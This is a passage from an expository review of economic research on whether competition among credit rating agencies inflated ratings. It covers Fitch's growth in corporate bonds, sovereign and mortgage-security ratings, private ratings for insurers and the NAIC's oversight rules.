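This comparison probably overstates the effect of competition. The estimates behind it imply that the default rate of investment-grade companies rose from about 0.3% to 0.5% between the two levels of competition, while the rate for speculative-grade companies fell from about 2.4% to 1.0%. Rating inflation would explain the rise, because weaker companies would be getting investment-grade ratings, but it would not explain the fall. If agencies moved the strongest speculative-grade companies up to investment grade, the remaining ones should default more often on average.

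The economic cycle is a more likely reason for the fall. Fitch's share was generally low in the late 1990s, and companies rated then faced the recession and bankruptcies of 2000 to 2002. Companies rated a few years later, when Fitch's share was higher, faced better economic conditions. The specification that gives the ratios of 7.7 and 2.2 does not control for the year.

Becker and Milbourn also ran versions that do adjust for it. With year and industry effects and the accounting controls, the link between ratings and defaults was still almost two-thirds weaker at the 75th percentile of Fitch's share than at the 25th. They then let the predictive power of ratings differ by year and by industry, in case defaults were harder to predict in some than in others. The estimated effect of competition fell by about half and was significant only at the 10% level. This last version estimated 53 coefficients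 from fewer than 200 defaults, so it could not be very precise. The default evidence supports the view that ratings became less informative, but much less strongly than the headline ratios suggest.

### Explanations other than competition

Fitch did not choose its industries at random, and it may have grown fastest where companies were borrowing heavily and doing well, which would also raise their ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested whether Fitch's market share was related to five measures of an industry's borrowing, profits and demand for ratings, allowing for delays of up to two years in either direction. Only one of the 25 estimates was significant at the 10% level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance.

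Fitch could instead have gained business in industries where credit risk was hard to judge and investors wanted another opinion. Ratings would then predict defaults badly in those industries whatever the agencies' standards. Company accounts should also have predicted defaults badly there, but Becker and Milbourn found that accounting ratios predicted defaults about as well where Fitch's share was high as where it was low. This makes the explanation less plausible, although it doesn't cover risks that never appear in the accounts.

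Issuers' choices about when to use Fitch are also unlikely to explain the higher ratings. Within an industry, Moody's and S&P rated bonds that Fitch also rated slightly lower, by about 0.09 notches after controls, possibly because companies with disappointing ratings were more likely to seek a third. If these choices drove the industry results, Moody's and S&P ratings would be lower on average in industries where Fitch was strong. They were higher, so issuers' choices may have hidden part of the effect of competition.

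Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009), in *Tiebreaker*, report that the bond database used in both studies is incomplete before 2000. The share of its bond issues with an S&P rating jumps from 58% at the end of 1999 to 94% in 2000, which suggests that many earlier S&P ratings are missing. These gaps would make Fitch's early share look too large, and year effects correct for this only if the gaps were similar in every industry. However, Becker and Milbourn report similar results when they repeat their tests of rating levels using only data from after 2000.

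They also tried to separate Fitch's growth from anything that attracted it to an industry later on. For this they used an instrumental variable, which is a stand-in for Fitch's actual share that later events could not have influenced. They took Fitch's share in each industry in 1995 and assumed that it moved in a straight line towards about 35% in 2006:

predicted share = 1995 share + (years since 1995 ÷ 11) × (35% − 1995 share)

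Fitch's predicted share halfway through the period is 22.5% in an industry where it started at 10%, and 32.5% in one where it started at 30%. The prediction uses only Fitch's 1995 share of each industry, so if Moody's and S&P became more generous in the first industry relative to the second, Fitch's response to later ratings cannot be the reason.

This method gave estimates of *b* from 5.7 to 14.3, several times the ordinary ones. The estimate with only year and industry effects was not statistically significant, but two that compared each company with itself were. Becker and Milbourn take the results as support for the direction of the effect but advise against inferring much about its size.

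The method also relies on the strong assumption that ratings were not improving for some unrelated reason in the industries where Fitch started smaller. If they were, the method would wrongly attribute the improvement to competition, because once the regression controls for permanent industry differences and common yearly changes, the prediction reflects only Fitch's faster growth in those industries.

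### The dispute over industry effects

Bae and colleagues object to this kind of inference because Fitch's share is a characteristic of a whole industry, so any unmeasured industry characteristic that affects both the share and the ratings can create a false link between them. When they use the same measure of competition but control for the bias from such characteristics, the relation between Fitch's share and ratings disappears. They conclude that competition did not lead to rating inflation.

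Becker and Milbourn include a fixed effect for each industry, but this removes only differences between industries that stay constant throughout the period. Suppose retailers' prospects improved after 2000 in ways that their accounts did not yet show. Moody's and S&P could reasonably have raised retailers' ratings, and Fitch could have expanded its retail team at the same time because investors had become more interested in the sector. Ratings would then be higher where Fitch was growing, even if no agency had changed its standards.

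Becker and Milbourn can fairly claim that the explanations they could measure, such as a borrowing boom, do not account for their results. Their finding about indebted companies is harder to dismiss, because it comes from comparing companies within the same industry and year. An unobserved industry change could explain it only if it affected indebted companies differently, which is possible, since good news for an industry may help its most indebted companies most.

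Bae and colleagues can claim that the average rise in ratings depends on how researchers control for unmeasured influences. That is a serious problem for a causal claim, but finding no relation does not prove that competition had no effect. Fitch's market share varies only by industry and year, so a control that absorbs more of the changes within industries also leaves less variation from which to detect an effect of competition, and an effect of a tenth of a notch would be easy to miss. Bae and colleagues' finding about the level of ratings also does not explain why ratings tracked yields and defaults less closely where Fitch had a larger market share, although unobserved industry changes might explain that too.

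In their review *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?*, Bae, Driss and Roberts (2017) call the effect of competition on corporate ratings an open question. The review is not independent of the critique, because Bae worked on both. But Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019), who had no part in either study, also describe the original finding as sensitive to controls for industry characteristics in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*.

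Hung and colleagues found that standards for US corporate ratings became stricter over these years. After they adjusted for companies' finances and other conditions, ratings were 2.6 notches lower in 2016 than in 1994. This finding and Becker and Milbourn's can both be true, because the year effects in Becker and Milbourn's regressions remove any general trend. Their results would then mean that Moody's and S&P tightened their standards less where Fitch was stronger. But if competition did loosen corporate ratings, something else tightened them by much more.

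Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is also incomplete. They argue that competition from Fitch reduced the future profits that gave Moody's and S&P a reason to protect their reputations. But an agency has one reputation across most of its business. A scandal over inflated real estate ratings would also damage trust in its ratings of transport companies, so the threat to future profits should affect its standards in every industry. Pressure from clients would better explain a difference between industries, because clients could more easily turn to Fitch where it was well established.

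Neither study covers mortgage securities or CDOs. Becker and Milbourn note that Fitch already had a substantial presence in structured finance early on, so that market offers no clear parallel to its entry into corporate bonds. They say this limits what their findings can explain about the financial crisis.

### What issuers gained from a third rating

The client-pressure explanation works only if Fitch offered issuers something they wanted. Becker and Milbourn saw no obvious advantage for a company in adding a Fitch rating to two disappointing ones. Bongaerts and colleagues found an advantage in the rules many institutions used to classify bonds, which counted the lower rating if a bond had two and the middle rating if it had three.

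Suppose Moody's rates a bond BBB-, the lowest investment grade, and S&P rates it BB+, the highest junk grade. With only these two ratings, the lower one applies and the bond counts as junk. If Fitch then rates it BBB- or higher, the middle rating becomes BBB- and the bond counts as investment grade. If Fitch rates it BB, the middle rating is BB+ and the bond is still junk. A third rating can therefore improve a bond's classification but never lower it. In July 2005, Lehman Brothers adopted the same middle-rating rule for the index that separated investment-grade from junk bonds, having previously used the lower of the Moody's and S&P ratings.

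Bongaerts and colleagues used data on US corporate bonds from 2000 to 2008 to test three explanations for why issuers bought Fitch ratings. A Fitch rating might give investors new information, which would be most valuable for companies that were hard to assess. An issuer might be shopping for a better grade anywhere on the scale. Or an issuer might want its bonds to qualify as investment grade rather than junk under regulators' rules, a motive the researchers call regulatory certification.

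The evidence fits certification best. A bond was about twice as likely to get a Fitch rating when Moody's and S&P were on opposite sides of the investment-grade line. Greater uncertainty about a company did not make a Fitch rating more likely. When Fitch's rating decided whether a bond counted as investment grade, the yield was about 41 basis points lower if Fitch rated it investment grade rather than junk. On $500 million of new borrowing, that would save about $2 million a year in interest. Elsewhere on the scale, a new Fitch rating had no significant effect on yields, even when it was better than the other two.

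Fitch's ratings also added little information about defaults. Bongaerts and colleagues scored the agencies on how well they predicted defaults one year ahead, using a measure that is 0% for random ratings and close to 100% for very accurate ones. Moody's scored 77.9%, S&P 76.5% and Fitch 71.8%. Adding Fitch's ratings to either Moody's or S&P's did not improve the predictions.

Fitch was more generous than Moody's and S&P on average, and may have been especially generous when its rating could decide whether a bond was investment grade. When the other two agencies disagreed, a new Fitch rating improved a bond's classification about 65% of the time. This rose to about 85% when they disagreed over investment-grade status. Bongaerts and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive evidence of rating shopping at the investment-grade boundary. It could also reflect catering by Fitch, since a company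 that pays for a deciding rating hopes for a favourable one.

These results explain why Fitch found customers, but they make it less clear how Fitch put pressure on Moody's and S&P. About 68% of the observations of bonds rated by both Moody's and S&P also had a Fitch rating, so the issuer had added a rating without replacing one. Outsiders do not know which companies refused to pay Moody's or S&P for their ratings, and Becker and Milbourn had no data on fees or revenue. Nobody has therefore shown how much business the two agencies lost, or feared losing, to Fitch in the industries where their grades rose.

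### Whether agencies delayed downgrades for important clients

Agencies can also favour a client by waiting to downgrade it, which keeps the company's borrowing costs down for longer and gives it time to recover. In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* (2004), Covitz and Harrison looked for such delays in about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. According to Bae and colleagues' 2017 review, the changes took place between 1997 and 2002, and 1,234 of them were downgrades.

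The test relies on investors noticing a company's problems without the agency's help. If an agency delays a downgrade, investors will have sold the company's bonds and pushed up their yields before the downgrade comes. Covitz and Harrison used bond prices to measure how far investors anticipated each downgrade. If agencies protected their clients, this anticipation should have been greatest for large issuers, which pay the most in fees, and for companies about to lose investment-grade status, which have the most to gain from a delay.

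Covitz and Harrison found instead that investors anticipated downgrades significantly less for both groups, which suggests that the agencies acted sooner. They conclude that concern for reputation mattered more than the conflict of interest. This makes sense if investors pay most attention to these downgrades, because a late one would then hurt the agency's reputation more.

Their finding is good evidence that Moody's and S&P did not routinely protect their most valuable corporate clients from downgrades. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the data end in 2002, when Fitch was still building its market share, and the test does not compare industries where Fitch was strong with those where it was weak. The test also could not detect an inflated initial rating if the agency downgraded the company promptly when its finances worsened.

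## Other markets where raters faced new competitors

Fitch's growth in US corporate bonds is only one episode, and economists still disagree about what it shows. If competition for fees makes agencies more generous, ratings should also have risen in other markets where established agencies lost market share or newcomers competed for business. Most studies of such markets do find looser ratings, though several have serious weaknesses. A few find the opposite, which helps explain when competition does harm.

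### S&P's market share around the world

Hung and colleagues, who found that US corporate ratings became stricter after 1994, also studied 26 other developed markets. Outside the United States, S&P's ratings of comparable companies fell by 4.3 notches between 1994 and 2016. One possible reason is that S&P's position had become more secure, which gave it more future profit to protect. To test this, Hung and colleagues divided the stock-market value of the companies S&P rated in each region by the value of all companies with long-term debt.

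| Region | S&P's share, 1994 | Highest share | S&P's share, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 81% | 91% (2001) | 87% |
| Europe | 40% | 79% (2009) | 68% |
| Asia Pacific | 24% | 68% (2004) | 31% |

S&P's ratings were stricter after years when its share was high. A one standard deviation rise in the share was associated with ratings 0.65 notches lower in the United States and 1.34 notches lower elsewhere. Both figures are several times larger than Becker and Milbourn's estimates for Fitch.

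These estimates are probably too large. S&P's share has only one value per region each year, so the US estimate in effect compares about twenty yearly values, and anything else that made ratings stricter over those decades would produce the same result. The later years also fit the theory badly. S&P's share fell in all three regions between 2009 and 2016, yet by the study's own estimates, standards tightened by a further 0.4 notches in the United States and 0.6 elsewhere. When Hung and colleagues related yearly changes in ratings to earlier changes in market share, they found an effect in the same direction but much smaller. A rise of the same size in S&P's share was followed a year later by ratings about 0.03 notches lower in the United States and 0.12 elsewhere, although the full effect could take longer to appear.

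Their evidence from Moody's is more specific. Moody's starts with a rating based on a company's reported accounts, corrects the accounts, and then adjusts the result for matters of judgment such as the quality of management. Where Moody's had a larger market share, its judgments were harsher, but its accounting corrections were not. Commercial pressure would be expected to affect the judgments more, because analysts have the most discretion over them.

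### Japan after a local agency gained US recognition

Hung and colleagues also studied an event that weakened S&P for reasons unrelated to its own ratings: the SEC's recognition of the Japan Credit Rating Agency (JCR) as an NRSRO in 2007. They compared S&P's ratings of Japanese companies with its ratings of companies elsewhere in Asia Pacific, from 2002 to 2006 and from 2007 to 2011. The Japanese ratings rose relative to the others. The statistical model does not measure this rise in notches, but the average width of a notch in the wider non-US sample suggests it was roughly 1.5 notches.

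S&P lost business in Japan, but it is hard to attribute the loss to JCR's new status because JCR's share fell too. S&P rated 8.6% of Japanese companies with long-term debt in 2006 and 5.0% in 2007, while JCR's share slipped from 15.5% in 2006 to 13.4% in 2010. A later version of the study was summarized by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where two of the researchers work. That summary gives higher figures for JCR but also shows a fall, from about 70% to 60% after recognition.

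S&P's loss of clients could itself explain the higher ratings. In the same study, companies were more likely to lose or give up an S&P rating when it was lower than their finances would predict. If such companies dropped S&P in Japan, the remaining ratings would look more generous even if S&P had not changed its standards. Japanese ratings had also been falling relative to those of neighbouring countries before 2007, so the two groups were already following different trends.

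### Ratings of governments

Agencies have a particular reason to compete to rate governments, because they normally rate a country's government before its companies. S&P gave 24 governments their first rating between 2000 and 2018, which led to first ratings for 141 banks and companies. These figures come from *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021), which covers 132 countries from 2000 to 2016.

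After Fitch's share of government ratings in a region rose by one standard deviation, Moody's ratings were about 1.6 notches higher and S&P's about one notch higher. The effect was stronger for governments that paid for their ratings, as one would expect if the agencies were catering to clients.

By contrast, Moody's, S&P and Fitch became stricter as DBRS, a smaller Canadian agency, expanded, although DBRS rated governments about 0.3 notches higher than the other agencies did. S&P became stricter even with governments that did not pay it. Vu and colleagues suggest that the larger agencies saw Fitch as a serious rival for clients, but responded to DBRS by protecting their own reputations and undermining its credibility.

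This explanation is plausible, but it was devised to fit the results. If higher ratings count as a response to one competitor and lower ratings as a response to another, almost any change could be attributed to competition. The European debt crisis could also explain the lower ratings. DBRS expanded from 2005 onwards, and the larger agencies cut the ratings of several European governments during the crisis, which began a few years later. Unless the controls fully capture the crisis, DBRS's growth will appear to have made the other agencies stricter.

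A single generous agency can matter even if its competitors stay strict. For a time, DBRS was the only one of the four agencies that rated Portugal investment grade. Its rating kept Portuguese bonds eligible as collateral at the European Central Bank and for the bank's bond purchases.

DBRS was the established agency in Canada, where S&P was expanding. Vu and colleagues describe a 2019 study of Canadian corporate bonds led by Bae. Bae's earlier work had challenged the Fitch result, but this study found that DBRS responded to S&P's growth with more favourable and less informative ratings.

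### New raters of mortgage securities after 2008

The market for commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) is more like the market for the products that failed in the crisis, because banks can shop for ratings in it. Around 2013 and 2014, DBRS and Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a US newcomer, took business from the three large agencies. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017), banks avoided Moody's after it asked for more protection against losses in the riskiest securities, and hired agencies with easier requirements. Asset Securitization Report's *CMBS Sponsors Avoid Big 3 Raters for BBB Tranches* cites a Barclays count of 28 tranches rated BBB-, ten of which had no rating from any of the three large agencies. Barclays thought the main reason was that issuers wanted to avoid larger cushions against losses.

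Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, found that newcomers to structured finance gave higher ratings than the established agencies. The gap was largest for interest-only tranches, which receive leftover interest from the loan pool and no principal. It often amounted to several notches, according to van Breemen, Fabozzi and Vink (2022), in *Intensified competition and the impact on credit ratings in the RMBS market*. The established agencies also seem to have become more generous in rating the types of product where newcomers gained market share, though Flynn and Ghent call the evidence for this only suggestive.

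Some of the newcomers' apparent generosity may come from ratings shopping. If banks hire a newcomer mainly when its preliminary rating is higher than its competitors', its published ratings will make it look more lenient than it is across all the deals it examined.

*Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) studies an unusually sudden loss of business at S&P. In July 2011, S&P found an inconsistency in how it rated "fusion" CMBS, which combine large loans with many small ones and make up about a third of the market. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal that was about to close, and the deal collapsed. For more than a year afterwards, no issuer hired S&P to rate fusion CMBS. S&P then published new criteria and gradually won business back.

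Baghai and Becker compared S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave to the same tranches, so differences in the underlying loans cannot explain the results. After the lockout, S&P's ratings rose by 0.1 to 0.3 notches relative to theirs. The increase was larger for big deals and for issuers that brought a lot of business. There was no similar relative increase in S&P's ratings of other kinds of CMBS, where it had not been shut out.

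This is stronger evidence than a correlation with market share, because S&P lost its clients over a procedural mistake, not over the level of its ratings. Ratings shopping could still explain part of the increase, since issuers may have rehired S&P only for deals it rated leniently. The episode also involved no new competitor, but it shows how an established agency behaved after losing its clients in a crowded market, a position much like that of the market's newcomers.

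Results for home mortgage securities are less consistent. In the first half of 2020, KBRA rated 52% of new US mortgage-backed securities and DBRS rated 32%. Van Breemen and colleagues studied tranches sold in the United States and Europe between 2017 and 2020. KBRA's ratings became more favourable than Moody's when Moody's gained market share, as they would if KBRA were trying to win business back. But between Moody's and DBRS, the agency gaining share tended to give the higher ratings.

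The second pattern suggests that lenient ratings may win business, rather than lost business leading to lenient ratings. Agencies would still be competing on standards, but market share would be a poor measure of competitive pressure. The study also found that the smaller agencies, especially KBRA, gave higher ratings to more powerful issuers, which is more consistent with catering.

The SEC fined one newcomer, KBRA, $2 million for failing to follow rating standards for CMBS and for securities backed by corporate loans, and imposed a larger penalty on another, Morningstar's rating agency, according to National Mortgage News' *Ratings shopping never died in CMBS market now facing crisis*.

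### A stricter newcomer in insurance

Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told the SEC in 2002 that new agencies had historically tried to attract issuers by offering higher ratings. He had an obvious interest in discouraging competitors, and S&P's earlier entry into another market had not followed this pattern.

For decades A.M. Best was the only agency that rated US insurers' financial strength, meaning their ability to pay claims. S&P entered the market in the late 1980s. It had full ratings on only 25 property and liability insurers in 1992 but on more than 250 by the end of the decade. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, estimated each insurer's probability of insolvency within a year from its public accounts. They found that S&P required a lower probability than A.M. Best for a similar grade. The insurers that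 bought an S&P rating also tended to be stronger than others with the same A.M. Best grade.

They attribute this to A.M. Best's broad grades, which left the safer insurers in each grade dissatisfied. Suppose the insurers in one grade have insolvency probabilities spread evenly between 0.2% and 1.0%. Buyers who know only the grade will assume 0.6%. If S&P gives its matching grade only to insurers below 0.4%, buyers will assume they average 0.3%. An insurer whose true probability is 0.3% can then charge more for its policies, so the S&P rating is worth paying for. If S&P instead gave its matching grade to every insurer in A.M. Best's grade, buyers would still assume 0.6%, and no insurer would gain from a second rating.

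The study finds that A.M. Best responded by disclosing more information, as one would expect from Hörner's account of competition. But unlike a typical newcomer, S&P already had a reputation in the bond market, which could help it attract customers and which it risked losing. The comparison of standards also depends on how well public accounts predict insolvency, since S&P may have known things about insurers that the accounts did not show.

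### Competition from banks

Companies can also do without a rating by borrowing from a bank. Ahmed (2014), in *Competition in lending and credit ratings*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, argues that the risk of losing customers to banks can lead even a monopoly agency to issue more informative ratings. A bank can investigate a borrower itself, but it charges more than equally informed bond investors would. Suppose a strong company would pay 5% on its bonds if investors knew how strong it was, 6% at a bank, and 7% on its bonds if its rating did not distinguish it from weaker companies. If the rating is uninformative, the company borrows from the bank. The agency loses its fee, and the remaining rated companies are weaker on average, so a rating becomes less valuable to them too.

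Ahmed tested this with two events that made bank loans more available relative to bonds. In 1989 the collapse of Drexel Burnham Lambert, the investment bank at the centre of the junk bond market, temporarily closed that market. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 made it easier for banks to operate across state lines, which mattered most to young companies. Ahmed measured how much a better rating reduced the yield on a new bond after accounting for other information about the issuer. This effect grew for junk bond issuers relative to investment-grade issuers after Drexel's collapse, and for young companies relative to older ones after the Riegle-Neal Act.

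The 1989 result may instead reflect investors paying more attention to all credit risk after a market collapse, which would make yields respond more to ratings even if the quality of ratings had not changed. The 1994 law caused no such panic, so it is the better test. Neither event provides much evidence about rivalry between agencies, since Ahmed's model contains only one agency.

### Why the direction differs

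In both cases, the customers an agency could win or lose were the strong ones, who wanted ratings that would set them apart. A bank selling mortgage securities, by contrast, wants a larger AAA tranche whether or not the loans deserve it, so agencies competing for its business gain by being lenient.

It also matters who uses the ratings. Insurance brokers often refuse to recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rates below A-, and companies buying cover have a direct interest in whether the insurer can pay. No regulation protected A.M. Best from new competitors. In the bond market, rules made a favourable rating valuable even if it gave investors no new information.

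Another possible reason, according to Baghai and Becker, is that S&P challenged a single incumbent in insurance, whereas Fitch challenged two in corporate bonds. A second rater gives dissatisfied customers their first alternative, and a third adds less. Because only one case of entry against a monopolist has been well studied, researchers cannot tell how much of the difference this explains.

### Private ratings for insurers' investments

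Insurers are also large buyers of bonds, and since about 2020 they have bought more with private ratings, which agencies show only to the issuer and selected investors. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate, gives each bond a designation that helps determine how much capital an insurer must hold against it. If an agency has rated the bond, the designation normally follows from the rating. Otherwise the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office assesses the bond itself. A generous rating can therefore lower an insurer's capital requirement even if the insurer knows the bond is riskier than its rating suggests, so the insurer has less reason to punish the agency.

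ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reports that privately rated securities grew from 2.5% of insurers' assets in 2020 to 4.1% in 2023. According to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), they made up 42% of the securities filings the NAIC reviewed in 2024, up from 25% a year earlier, and small and mid-sized agencies issued more than 80% of the private ratings insurers used. The growth has continued, and S&P Global (2026), the parent company of the S&P agency, found that privately rated bonds made up 9.7%, or nearly $30 billion, of US life insurers' bond purchases in the third quarter of 2025.

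NAIC analysts looked at 109 securities that moved in 2023 from the valuation office's assessment to a private rating. About 97% received a better designation as a result. The private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* gives the gap as 3.01 notches for smaller agencies and 1.9 for large ones.

Fitch cited these figures in a report critical of smaller agencies. KBRA replied that the NAIC had retracted its study months earlier, and that 109 securities were a tiny sample of the 8,152 privately rated ones that insurers held. Fitch answered that NAIC studies from 2022 had reached similar conclusions. KBRA also says its research shows consistent performance for its published and unpublished ratings. Egan-Jones, another small agency, told Carrier Management (2023) that only one of its ratings had ended in default in 2022, although its rating levels implied more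 than 50 would.

KBRA's objection to the sample is fair, and how securities came to be in the sample is a bigger problem than its size. Insurers have most reason to obtain a private rating when they expect it to be higher than the valuation office's assessment, so these 109 securities probably overstate the usual gap. The comparison also cannot show whether the agencies were too lenient or the office too strict. Default records could settle that, but Egan-Jones's covers only one year, which is far too short, especially for private loans, because their lenders can often renegotiate before a borrower defaults.

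The NAIC went ahead with new rules. A proposal in 2023 would have let the valuation office override a rating that differed from its own assessment by three notches or more. While regulators debated it, a growing number of insurers stopped buying deals rated by KBRA and Egan-Jones, according to the investment bank Piper Sandler. In August 2024 the NAIC gave the office power to review and challenge any rating the office does not consider a reasonable measure of risk. The rule was due to take effect in January 2026, but KBRA (2026) reported in June that it had been delayed. According to NAIC minutes from later in 2026, the power was operational.

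## Ratings of mortgage-backed securities

Most of the evidence so far concerns corporate bonds, governments and insurers, but the ratings that failed in 2007 and 2008 were mainly of securities backed by home mortgages. Using detailed data on the underlying loans, researchers have found that AAA tranches sold in 2006 had less protection than earlier ones backed by similar loans. It is much harder to show that competition was the reason, because the same two or three agencies rated almost every deal.

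### How loan data became a AAA tranche

*MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) describes how the agencies rated a pool of home loans. An agency entered the features of each loan, including whether the borrower had documented their income, into a statistical model. It then simulated many possible paths for house prices and interest rates and calculated the pool's losses on each path. To get a higher grade, a tranche had to withstand rarer and more severe losses.

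Excess spread protected bondholders in addition to subordination. Borrowers usually pay more interest than a deal needs to cover its expenses and its payments to bondholders, and this excess absorbs losses first. The invented figures below show how an agency could calculate the size of a tranche from simulated losses.

| Simulated house prices | Loans that default | Loss on each defaulted loan | Loss on the pool | Loss after 4.5 points of excess spread |
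|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 8% | 30% | 2.4% | None |
| Flat | 20% | 40% | 8% | 3.5% |
| Falling sharply | 45% | 50% | 22.5% | 18% |

If a AAA tranche has to withstand a sharp fall in house prices, the agency requires 18% subordination, so $820 million of a $1 billion pool can be rated AAA. A BBB- tranche that only has to withstand flat prices needs 3.5% subordination.

The result depends heavily on judgment. If the agency assumes that only 40% of loans would default in the sharp fall, with a loss of 45% on each, the required subordination drops to 13.5% and the AAA tranche grows by $45 million. The agencies also made subjective adjustments for the quality of the lender and the reliability of its data. Moody's based its house price forecasts partly on recent price growth, so a boom lowered the losses it expected.

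### Smaller cushions for the same risk

Ashcraft and colleagues studied 3,144 deals issued from 2001 to 2007, which contained 12.1 million loans and covered nearly 90% of the market. About half were subprime. The others were Alt-A deals, whose borrowers had better credit histories but were more likely to have interest-only loans or little proof of income. On average, 82.4% of a subprime deal and 93.1% of an Alt-A deal were rated AAA.

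To measure standards, they needed an estimate of risk that the agencies could have made at the time, so they built a simple model of the probability that a loan would be in serious default a year after the lender made it. The model used only features that the agencies also considered. They re-estimated the model for each half-year of deals, using only earlier data. For a deal issued in early 2006, for example, they used data up to September 2005.

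They then related each deal's AAA subordination to its predicted default rate, its excess spread, any outside bond insurance and how concentrated its loans were in a few states. They used the change in subordination over time that these factors could not explain as their measure of rating standards.

Rating standards became stricter from 2001 to the end of 2004. Between early 2005 and mid-2007, actual subordination stayed roughly flat while the loans became much riskier. Adjusted for risk, subordination fell by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals. Ashcraft and colleagues describe both falls as about half of average subordination, but by their averages the subprime fall was closer to three-quarters. On these estimates, a $1 billion subprime deal in mid-2007 could carry about $130 million more AAA notes than an equally risky deal at the start of 2005.

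The averages for subprime deals show how the loans changed:

| | 2001 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the deal rated AAA | 90.1% | 83.5% | 80.5% | 80.4% | 80.3% |
| Loans as a share of house value | 81.9% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Loans with little or no proof of income or assets | 24.8% | 36.8% | 42.4% | 46.0% | 45.1% |
| Local house price growth over the previous year | 9.0% | 15.6% | 17.7% | 12.5% | 3.0% |

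Moody's told the Senate that between 2003 and 2006 it had raised its loss forecasts for subprime pools, and the protection it required for them, by about 30%. This is consistent with the smaller AAA shares in the table. But after 2004 the risk grew faster than the protection.

The size of the decline depends on the default model, but its direction is more certain, because early defaults were rising and house price growth was slowing while cushions stayed the same. The decline alone doesn't show that the agencies loosened their standards deliberately. Slowing house prices account for about half of it, and an agency that ignored short-term price movements on principle would have looked strict during the boom and lax as it ended. But Ashcraft and colleagues find that standards fell even when they hold price growth constant, and the agencies' forecasts followed recent prices.

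The agencies may also have been slow to learn from defaults. Loans made in 2001 and 2002 had relatively high early defaults and those made from 2003 to 2005 had low ones, so an agency that reacted late would first have tightened its standards and then loosened them.

The third possibility is that fees mattered more than reputation at the peak of the market, when banks issued about 250 deals a quarter. This fits the models in which booms lower standards, but those models fit the earlier years less well, because standards became stricter as the number of subprime deals in the sample rose from 63 in 2001 to 286 in 2004. Mathis and colleagues' model also predicts lax standards in a boom when there is only one rater, so the timing alone is weak evidence about the effect of competition.

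The number of ratings per deal doesn't explain the decline in risk-adjusted subordination either. Between 2004 and 2007, the share of deals rated by all three large agencies fell from 61% to 34% for subprime and rose from 4% to 29% for Alt-A, yet the decline occurred in both markets.

### Risks that the ratings missed

Ashcraft and colleagues also compared deals issued in the same quarter. If two deals have the same subordination, the agencies have in effect judged their loans equally risky, so nothing known at the time should predict which will do worse. But when the simple default model predicted a 10% higher default rate for one deal, that deal had 8% to 15% more defaults in its first year.

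The ratings were particularly weak on loans with little or no documentation, whose borrowers stated their own income and could exaggerate it. Among deals with the same predicted default rate, a deal with ten percentage points more of these loans had roughly 7% more early defaults if it was subprime and 3% more if it was Alt-A. Deals with more of these loans also had larger losses and deeper downgrades by August 2009.

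The same weaknesses appeared in every year from 2001 to 2007, including years whose loans performed well, so the housing crash cannot fully explain them. In most years the simple model predicted early defaults better than the agencies' subordination did. For subprime deals from 2005, other features of the deal explained 3% of the variation in early defaults. Adding subordination raised this to 15%, and adding the model's prediction instead raised it to 45%. The comparison favours the model because it was designed to predict defaults in the first year, while ratings concern losses over the life of the deal. Even so, the agencies had more information than went into the model and should have been able to use it.

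Skreta and Veldkamp's theory predicts that ratings shopping inflates ratings more when securities are harder to judge, and undocumented loans are hard to judge. But the agencies' models may instead have underestimated how much the quality of these loans was falling. The error was already present in 2001, so it looks more like a lasting flaw in the models than a response to growing commercial pressure, although it did get worse in subprime deals during the boom. Subprime deals with only one rating also did badly, which is consistent with issuers hiding worse ratings, but they made up only 0.3% of subprime deals. Ashcraft and colleagues say their results are not conclusive about the role of incentives.

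Lower standards did not make most AAA mortgage securities worthless. According to *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, AAA securities lost an average of 2.3% by 2013, subprime AAA securities did particularly well, and the misrating of AAA securities was modest. That average loss is $23,000 per $1 million, far above Moody's five-year benchmark of $16 for Aaa and close to its benchmark for the highest speculative grade. But the benchmarks are averages over good and bad times, and these losses came from the worst housing crash in decades. A tranche that repaid in full could still have been rated too generously if its holders took more risk than a AAA grade implied.

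### Whether large issuers got better ratings

If agencies were afraid of losing business, they should have been most generous to the issuers that brought them the most. He, Qian and Strahan (2011) tested this in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, using private mortgage securities issued from 2000 to 2006. The ten largest issuers sold between 55% and 68% of the deals each year, so a few clients had much more power over the agencies than any company issuing ordinary bonds.

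In 2000 the typical deal was just over 96% AAA for both large and small issuers. AAA shares then fell, more so for small issuers, and by 2006 large issuers' share was about ten percentage points higher. Most of this gap disappears after controlling for other factors, with an issuer holding 10% of the market having a AAA share only 1.5 to 2 points higher than a very small one. When the researchers compared each issuer only with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant. They argue that this test removes too much of the variation in issuer size, since firms such as Countrywide and Lehman Brothers were among the largest issuers every year.

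A bigger difficulty is that He and colleagues had limited data on the loans. Large issuers might have had larger AAA tranches because their loans were safer or because they used their power to get the same rating for worse loans, so the AAA share may be a poor measure of favouritism. The researchers therefore compared the yields investors demanded on tranches with the same rating.

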